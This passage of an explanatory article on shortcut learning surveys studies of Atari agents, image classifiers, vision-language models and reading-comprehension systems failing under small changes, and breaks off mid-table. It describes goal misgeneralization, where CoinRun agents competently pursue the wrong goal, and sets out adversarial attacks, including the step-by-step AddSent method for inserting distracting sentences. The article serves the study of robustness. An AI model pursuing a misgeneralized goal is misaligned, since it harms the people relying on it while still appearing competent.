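IMPALA is also the best evidence against the study's title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Averaged over the changed games, its scores stayed above those of professional game testers on the originals. In Breakout it lost three quarters of its score but still had 76 points, while a tester gets about 30. It also kept nearly all of its modest skill at Pong, so agents don't inevitably learn that shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's training procedure makes it more robust,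 but they did not isolate the cause, and IMPALA also had a more complex network. The drops in score show how much of an agent's skill depends on details of the original game, not whether the agent can outscore a person.

### How well people adapted

Blüml and colleagues can call these changes simplifications because they tested them with human players. They recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each person one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for another 15.

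Blüml and colleagues give the number of participants as 128 in two places and 134 in another. The 128 is the better figure because they explain how they reached it. Of the 160 people who completed the study, they excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or had reported technical problems. They don't explain the 134. Either way, there were only eight or nine people per game.

Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. In some games, such as Freeway, the improvement is beyond reasonable doubt. The 95% interval for the average there was 12 to 22 crossings with moving cars and 32 to 39 with stopped ones. In others, such as Pong, the improvement could easily be chance. The average margin there went from −15.2 (95% interval −18 to −10) to −12.2 (−17 to −6). The formula gives a 55% rise for this three-point gain because people's original scores were so close to those of random play.

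Everyone played the changed version last, and no comparison group played the original twice, so some of the smaller gains may come from having had more practice. In Asterix, the change also made points easier to score. The random-play score rose from 219 to 2,063, so people's much higher scores don't prove that they found the game easier. The sample instructions for Freeway include the fact that all the cars have stopped, which is useful information that no agent received.

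These problems weaken the claim that people improved, but the argument depends only on their performance not collapsing. The study shows this convincingly for most of the games. The agents' losses were so large that the contrast with people would hold even if the human results contained sizable errors.

People's scores fell in two games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change replaced two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player. This change is hard to call a simplification, and every deep agent tested scored zero. People's scores also fell in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze was different. After subtracting random play, people lost about 37% of their score and DQN about 90%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route through the first maze that was useless in the second. If the second explanation is right, people also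 learned a shortcut, after less than half an hour of play. But the intervals overlap widely, and in the smaller 2024 study people's average score rose when the maze changed.

### When the skill transfers and the goal does not

The agents failed differently in Kangaroo than in Pong. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey at the top of the screen, and she earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The simplified version removes the monkeys and coconuts, so nothing stands in her way. People's scores rose about fivefold, but the agents scored almost nothing. According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents had learned to prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey.

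In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on Kangaroo without the monkeys and coconuts, and it still scored zero after 10 million frames. An agent starts with random moves, which almost never get the kangaroo to the top of the screen. With the monkeys present, it could easily earn rewards by chance. People know the goal from the instructions, so the empty level is easier for them. Making a game easier for people therefore doesn't always make it easy for an agent. The Pong result is stronger in this respect, because agents could learn the changed version perfectly well.

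Delfosse and colleagues compare the Pong shortcut with a result from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still ran to the end of the level.

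The CoinRun agents could still run and jump, but they used those skills to pursue something other than the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It is easier to miss than a failure like falling into every pit, because an agent that runs smoothly to the wrong place still looks competent. It can also be worse in practice, since a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

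More varied training, the most natural remedy, removes a shortcut only if it breaks the particular coincidence that the shortcut depends on. In CoinRun, a computer generates the levels, so the agents had practised on many layouts and backgrounds. That variety taught them to handle new levels, but the coin was still at the end of each one.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

Another remedy is to build into agents the knowledge people seem to bring to these games, starting with the idea that the screen shows separate objects. Schema Networks did this for Breakout. Blüml and colleagues tested several newer object-based agents, all trained with PPO, on the HackAtari variations. Some received simplified images that marked only where the objects were, and others received a list of objects with their positions.

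Changes of colour had little effect on these agents. One that received only the objects' shapes scored 259 on ordinary Breakout and 256 with a red paddle and ball, while ordinary PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. The first agent's stable score is expected, because its input contains no colours.

The results were different when the gameplay changed. The same kind of agent scored 96 in Boxing, but −65 when the two boxers swapped sides. Ordinary PPO, which saw the full picture, fell only from 99 to 57. In Kangaroo without enemies, none of the object-based agents scored anything. Across the 15 games, the best of them was SCoBots, which chooses its actions with a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects) and lost less than 30% of its score on 9 games. Some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million frames, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the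 others.

An agent that receives a list of objects can't use shortcuts that depend on colour or background, but it can still use shortcuts that depend on the objects themselves. In Pong, for example, it can rely on the position of the opponent's paddle just as easily when it gets that position as a number.

How the agent receives the positions turns out to matter as well. Most object-based agents get them as coordinates on the screen. In Asterix, the player collects cauldrons, and one that is five steps to the right calls for the same move wherever the player is. But the screen coordinates are different each time, so the agent has to learn the move again for each place. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe every object by its position relative to the player:

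$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the difference between their positions is (0, 5). The difference is the same when the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), so what the agent learns in one place applies in the other. The objects' velocities are also expressed relative to the player's.

Derstroff and colleagues trained the same network with each kind of coordinate on 13 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional tester, it scored 0.54 with screen coordinates and 1.10 with relative ones. On ten HackAtari variations, its score fell by 30% with screen coordinates and 4% with relative ones.

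Another test shifted the whole picture slightly, which doesn't change the game. An agent that played from pixels lost 88% of its score, the network with screen coordinates lost 50%, and the one with relative coordinates lost about 1%. The last result follows from arithmetic, because adding the same amount to both positions leaves their difference unchanged. The 88% loss is more informative because it shows how heavily an ordinary agent can depend on where things are on the screen.

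The two studies are hard to compare, so the 4% loss may not mean that the problem Blüml and colleagues found a year earlier is solved. The agent that played from pixels lost only 7% on the same ten variations, although agents of that kind had collapsed on many of the 2025 variations. Only one of the ten, the still ice blocks in Frostbite, was also in the human study. Derstroff and colleagues also averaged only the middle half of the results, so a collapse on one or two games would hardly affect the average. The fair comparison is between the two kinds of coordinates, where relative positions have a large advantage.

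The researchers still have to supply a lot of knowledge. They took perfect object positions from the game's memory and chose by hand which object to measure them from. They tested this choice in a simple game of tag that they built. The agent caught its target about 22 times in 500 steps with positions measured from the agent itself, 1.4 times with positions measured from a fixed landmark, and 0.7 times with positions measured from an irrelevant moving object. So the improvement comes from telling the agent which relations matter, which someone has to know in advance.

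### Agents in 2026

Ordinary agents, which get no such help, still fail these tests. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly and make changes that were impossible through the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games scored lower under most of the changes, including simplifications and new graphics that didn't affect play. Delfosse and colleagues caution that not every change makes a fair test, because some alter the goal or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting simplifications, visual changes and harder variants separately.

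The rewritten games also run much faster. An agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which makes it practical to vary a game's rules and graphics throughout training, as Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues suggest. Researchers could then easily run the test still missing for Breakout, in which an agent trains on many versions of the game and then plays a new one.

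*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games. The models received the rules in advance, and the game paused while they decided what to do. Specialised agents came first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available, even though the general-purpose models had read about chickens, roads and kangaroos and could take instructions in words. The general-purpose models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some repeated old sequences of actions whatever the screen showed. Newer models may do better, but the study changed none of the games, so we don't know whether a model that can explain Freeway would also cross the road when the cars stop.

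## Photographs with changed textures, backgrounds and pixels

The Atari agents each practised in one small artificial world, which may be why they relied on its incidental details. Networks that recognise photographs train on much more varied material, usually ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "tabby cat" and "golf ball". Around 2018, several groups changed photographs one property at a time to find out what these networks had learned. They mostly tested convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, as the A3C agent did. Those networks are no longer current, but researchers have run similar tests on models released up to 2026.

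### Cows on the beach

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, its labels included "cow" and "pasture", each with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". This looks like the same shortcut of using grass to recognise cows. Geirhos and colleagues cite the opposite mistake, a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

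Beery and colleagues used camera traps to measure how well a network labels animals in places it wasn't trained on. These cameras stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. They trained the network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animals in new pictures from the same ten locations and 41% in pictures from nine other locations in the region.

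They then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping halved the loss in accuracy, from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The background probably accounts for much of the loss, but a new location also means a new camera, angle and lighting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background as changing only the background would.

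The study also lacked a human baseline. Some of the animals are so dark, distant or well hidden that biologists flip through neighbouring frames to identify them. Geirhos and colleagues cite other experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their performance dropped much less than that of networks when the surroundings were missing.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

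An object is harder to separate from its texture than from its background. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

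People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then saw a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and then picked one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
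| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, and the percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. There was also no right answer, as participants were told in the instructions, and a network that labels a picture "elephant" is correct about the skin. The test measures a preference, and we need other evidence to call that preference a shortcut.

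Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate one patch to another, so it can't recognise an overall shape. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the right category was among its five best guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Small patches of texture are therefore enough to classify most of the photographs correctly by this measure. When the researchers repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, the restricted network scored only 10%, even after training on the repainted pictures.

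An unrestricted ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, where its five best guesses included the right category 83% of the time. By the same measure, the network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16% on repainted pictures. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data, and the same kind of network could learn to rely on shape. Training on both sets of pictures and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy on ordinary photographs slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%.

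### One pixel to the side

Shifting a photograph by one pixel leaves every object, texture and background unchanged, and people can't see the difference. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that such a shift can change a network's answer up to 30% of the time. The 30% figure comes from photographs that they had shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, unlike anything in training. With ordinary cropped photographs, the answer changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network.

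Convolutional networks are supposed to be immune to this. If a filter responds to an ear, moving the ear by a distance $\delta$ moves the response $r$ by the same distance, and the total response across the image does not change:

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

But most networks save computation by keeping only some of the responses, for example every second one. Suppose that a filter responds with a 1 at position 4 and a 0 everywhere else, and that the network keeps the even positions. The kept responses add up to 1. After a shift of one pixel, the 1 is at position 5, the network discards it, and the total is 0. One of the tested networks, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so the total is guaranteed to stay the same for only one shift in 3,600.

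Engineers can blur the responses before discarding any, so that part of each one is kept. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring turns a single response into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value leaves either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the position, and both add up to 8. But the network then suppresses weak responses. If it drops everything below 5, it loses both 4s but keeps the 6, so the two positions give different results again. In networks with this kind of blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer for about 15% of the shrunken photographs.

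Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore small shifts only for typical pictures, even though training normally uses randomly placed crops of each photograph. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centred close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

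Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, later tested both obvious remedies, much more training data and networks designed to ignore shifts. For the first, they tested DINOv2 and open-CLIP, which were trained on enormous image collections (over two billion images for open-CLIP). For the second, they tested AFC, a network designed to be unaffected by shifts in which the pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. They used more realistic shifts, like those from turning a camera slightly, where one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. The table shows how often the label stayed the same after a random one-pixel shift, and how often it stayed the same under every shift of the given size.

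| Network | Random shift, 1 pixel | All shifts, 1 pixel | All shifts, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 99.5% | 98.7% | 89.9% |

DINOv2 was roughly half as unstable as ResNet-50, but open-CLIP was no more stable than ResNet-50, so scale alone does not reliably reduce instability. The comparison slightly disadvantages open-CLIP, because its labels came from the most similar known pictures instead of from a trained classifier.

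The last row shows Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, which does not change the network. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. The remedy lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures. They checked which of 1,300 other pictures in the same category the network treated as most similar, and counted a failure if any one-pixel shift changed the answer, so the 40% is not the share of labels that change. With 1,300 golf balls to choose from, two can be almost equally similar to the original, and a small shift can easily change which one ranks first.

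Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, are also sensitive to small shifts. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. For 19% of the pictures, at least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the figure was 17%. A single shift changed the answer only 7% or 8% of the time. The questions also came from a set designed to be difficult for such models, so everyday questions would probably give lower figures.

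More recent models still have the problem. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made science pictures very slightly brighter or darker. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of the pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, although both answered more than 90% of the original questions correctly. The smaller open models Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B changed their answers on 48% and 62%. Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes. Others may have nothing to do with the exposure, because a model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same picture.

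### Noise and blur

Random grain and blur destroy information, unlike a one-pixel shift. People's accuracy also falls if the picture is bad enough, so we can't attribute the network's whole drop in accuracy to a flaw in the network.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It consists of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other common kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness, meaning the additional errors that the damage causes, between AlexNet, from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets that followed it. The newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures, and the damage added about as many errors as before.

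Different training reduced this limitation. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures handled almost every kind of distortion they tried better than the ordinary one did. It matched or surpassed people on some distortions, although it had not trained on any of them. Blurring was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had learned to use it.

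A good score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a model can handle other kinds of changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark has three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no shifted, rotated or partly hidden objects.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a network fail. The attacker computes whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's score for a wrong label, then changes all the pixels accordingly. An altered photograph of a dog looks the same as the original to people, but the network may label it a cat with high confidence. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, and a network that copes well with noise can still be easy to attack.

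Pixel changes too small to see can make a network mislabel a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these invisible patterns carry real information about the label. Many researchers had regarded the failures as flukes, gaps in what the network had learned that an attacker could find. The failures also look like strong evidence that the network has learned something superficial.

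Their argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of features. Suppose that the task is to tell cats ($y = 1$) from dogs ($y = -1$), and let a feature $f(x)$ be some number computed from the picture $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each picture:

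$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

A "non-robust" feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards the network for using any feature that meets the first, so a network will use non-robust features if the data contain them.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that networks can use to classify them. They altered photographs so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. To a person, this training set showed dogs labelled "cat" and similar errors. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Since the visible animals in its training set didn't match their labels, it must have learned from the invisible patterns, and these must also occur in real photographs of cats.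 This also explains why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others, since networks that train on similar photographs learn to use the same patterns.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the invisible patterns are not superficial in the sense of being overfitted, because they predict the labels of new photographs. But the experiment does not rule out that they are superficial in another sense, that they merely accompany cats and are no part of what people mean by "cat". Grass likewise predicts cows in most photographs, though it is no part of what people mean by "cow". The test photographs also came from the same source as the originals of the training pictures, so the patterns could be a by-product of how people collected or processed the pictures.

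One defence of the networks is that they rely on different features from people, and that calling those features superficial only expresses a preference for our own. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes this possibility seriously, suggesting that people may miss the features because their eyesight is too coarse or because they can't take in fine detail spread over a whole picture. In that case, a network that uses them has an ability that people lack. The difference between people and networks may also be smaller than it seems. In one experiment that the paper describes, people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and for most of the images they did much better than chance.

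The reply rebuts the claim that networks have learned nothing real about cats, but it doesn't answer Marcus's question of whether they have the concepts that people attribute to them. A network that changes "dog" to "cat" because of a pattern nobody can see is not using the word as people do, even if the pattern predicts the label well. A feature that an attacker can easily reverse is also unreliable in practice, even if it was informative in every photograph before the attack.

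### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

Recognition networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and no label is clearly right for a cat with an elephant's skin. Vision-language models can answer questions that have a right answer, such as how many legs an animal has. But they were also trained on a lot of text about animals, so they may answer from that text without using the picture.

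In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, took stars off flags and removed rows from chessboards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 2% for animals, 6% for logos, 9% for flags, 2% for game boards and 26% for chess pieces.

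Across all the tasks, 76% of the models' answers were the ones that would have been right for the familiar version, so most of the errors were not miscounts. When the researchers asked directly whether, for example, a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs", the models were right only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so the test wasn't trivial for them, but they did much better than the models.

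In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with better controls. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable part, kept most of the counts small, and gave people and models the same multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
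| Gemma-4-31B | not given | 64.6% |

The human scores are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes but can't explain a gap of 48 points. The models' 49.5% also looks better than it is, because guessing would score 25% on four-option questions. About three quarters of the errors on altered pictures were again the usual number. Models noticed added parts more often than missing ones. They gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

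The two studies used different pictures and question formats, so we can't conclude that models improved from 2% to nearly 50% in a year. The 2026 study does show that the failure persisted in models released that year. Larger models did better in most open families, and the best open models beat both commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the 16 models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main comparison. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

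### The illusion illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman drew the same arrangement with lines that really did differ in length, and asked vision-language models about them. According to *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the models reported an optical illusion although there was none. Ullman called this the "illusion illusion".

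Vo and colleagues measured the effect with six classic illusions, each in its original form and in a version where the usual answer was wrong. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, the two central circles look unequal but are the same size, while in the altered version they really are different sizes. The five models could name every original illusion and state its usual answer. They were right 51% of the time on the full set but only 24% on the altered versions, which implies about 78% on the originals. Guessing would give about 50% on both, so the models were mostly giving the usual answer, which was right for half of the pictures.

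The average score hides this and is also inflated. Vo and colleagues' average accuracy of 17% across seven tasks includes the unaltered illusions. Counting only the altered ones lowers it to about 13%.

### Information that models have and don't use

A model might give the usual number of legs because it can't make out the extra one. To test this, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn the picture into numbers for the rest of the model to process. The classifier could tell the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy, so the information was available, although the rest of the model may not have been able to use it easily.

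Recognising the subject seems to trigger the usual answer. Removing or replacing the background raised the models' accuracy from 17% to 38% in Vo and colleagues' tests. In *CounterCount*, blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4 points, while calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, evidently because the models recognised the parrot from the picture. When the models answered wrongly, they also tended to give the relevant parts less attention (the weight a model gives to each piece of its input). Artificially increasing the attention to those parts raised accuracy by about 3 points.

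Warning the models helped about as much. Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some pictures were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models' accuracy rose to 54%. People had already been counting, and their accuracy stayed at 98%.

Another remedy is to show the model the relevant part more clearly. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) added crops, enlargements and outlines to altered pictures of objects, logos and brain scans. Without these aids, GPT-5 scored 78% on the originals and 47% on the altered pictures. Crops and enlargements helped the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models gained little or got worse. Each prompt first mentioned what is usually true, which made the questions less neutral than in the other studies and may have encouraged the wrong answer.

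Training on unusual pictures works better, within limits. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Both models' scores on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. The gains on the altered logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent.

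## Reading passages with one sentence added

A vision-language model can give the usual number of legs without using the picture, because it learned the number from text. Such prior knowledge is less useful on the reading tests that Marcus cited, because the answer is always in the passage. A system can still find the answer by a shortcut, such as picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

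### Finding the answer in a passage

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 questions in total. A system receives a paragraph and a question and must pick the span, or run of consecutive words, that answers the question.

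The main measure is F1, which gives partial credit when the system's span overlaps with the correct one. If $P$ is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the system included, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is "monsoon trough" and the system picks "movement of the monsoon trough". The measure ignores "the", so $P$ is 2/4, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A system's score is its average over all questions, so an F1 of 75% doesn't mean it answered exactly three quarters correctly. By mid-2017 the best system scored 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%.

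### Quarterback Jeff Dean

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether these systems had learned more than word matching. In one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a neural network called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the passage. BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence has a different number, names a different game and doesn't give anyone's age.

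Their main procedure, AddSent, builds such a sentence in four steps:

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. **Choose a fake answer.** The program sorts answers into 26 types and has one fake answer for each. In this example it is "Central Park".
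3. **Combine the two.** About 50 grammatical rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people check it.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

AddSent then tries every approved version on the system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random. Two other methods add text that doesn't need to make sense. AddAny searches for the ten words, in any order, that most lower a particular system's score, choosing from common words and words in the question. AddCommon does the same with common words only.

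Jia and Liang ran the first two tests on sixteen published systems and all four tests on four systems. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Addition to the passage | Sixteen systems | Four systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.7% | 92.6% |
| AddOneSent | 46.6% | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| AddSent | 36.4% | 31.3% | 79.5% |
| AddCommon | not tested | 46.1% | not tested |
| AddAny | not tested | 6.7% | not tested |

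Most of people's 13-point loss on AddSent comes from counting only the worst result for each question. With up to five versions of a question, some group of readers is likely to get at least one wrong, even if the added sentence confuses nobody. On AddOneSent, which avoids this problem, people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost about 29. When an added sentence made one of the four systems fail, the wrong answer came from that sentence 97% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

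AddSent makes its sentence by changing the meaning of the question, though the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang therefore contrast it with the invisible pixel changes that make image networks fail. Image networks react too much to a change that means nothing, while the reading systems react too little to a change in meaning, such as the difference between "ABC" and "NBC", and so treat a sentence about something else as an answer to the question. Jia and Liang call this overstability. Their error analysis supports this explanation, since the systems resisted the added sentence more often when the original passage repeated a phrase from the question word for word. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the added sentence with few words in common with the question.

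The ungrammatical sequences seem to exploit weaknesses more specific to each system. When AddAny tuned its sequences to one system, that system's score fell to 7.6%, but the other three still scored between 54% and 61% on the same passages. Sentences from AddSent transferred much better, which suggests that the systems all relied on matching words.

This habit also appears outside deep learning. One of the sixteen systems was logistic regression, a simple statistical method with no hidden layers, which scored candidate answers on features the researchers had chosen by hand. Its F1 fell from 50.4% to 23.2%, a relative drop of 54%, compared with 52% for the average of all sixteen. Marcus was right that the neural networks were superficial readers, but a much simpler system seems to have learned the same superficial method from the data.

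### Training on the added sentences

Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages that already contained such sentences. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, nearly as high as on ordinary passages. But when they moved the added sentence from the end to the beginning and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", the retrained system scored 39.2%, hardly better than the original system's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of names.

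Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both of these clues. They inserted the extra sentence at a random place and drew each fake answer from the many real answers of the same type in SQuAD. They trained a stronger system on each kind of data, with these F1 scores:

| Training data | Ordinary passages | Added at the end | Added at a random place | Added at the start, new fake answers |
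|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.7% | 42.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| With AddSent sentences | 83.8% | 79.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| With varied sentences | 83.5% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

The benefit of varied training therefore carried over to new positions and names. But all of these sentences were made in much the same way, by changing a question and attaching a false answer, so we can't tell from these results how the system would handle another kind of distractor.

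Transfer was weaker between attacks that differed more. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained systems against small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers that represent words inside the network. This improved ordinary scores but did not reliably defend against Jia and Liang's sentences. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) used the same general method and found a gain of about 5% in F1 on those sentences.

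### When one sentence follows from another

Word matching is also a tempting shortcut in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and judges whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 such pairs, were using three rules of thumb:

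| Heuristic | What it assumes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

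The rules usually work on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a system could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and keep the heuristic.

Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems, including BERT, a language model that had learned from a large amount of text before training on MNLI. All four scored at least 93% on the pairs where the heuristics were right. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions and on the HANS pairs where each heuristic was wrong.

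| System | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
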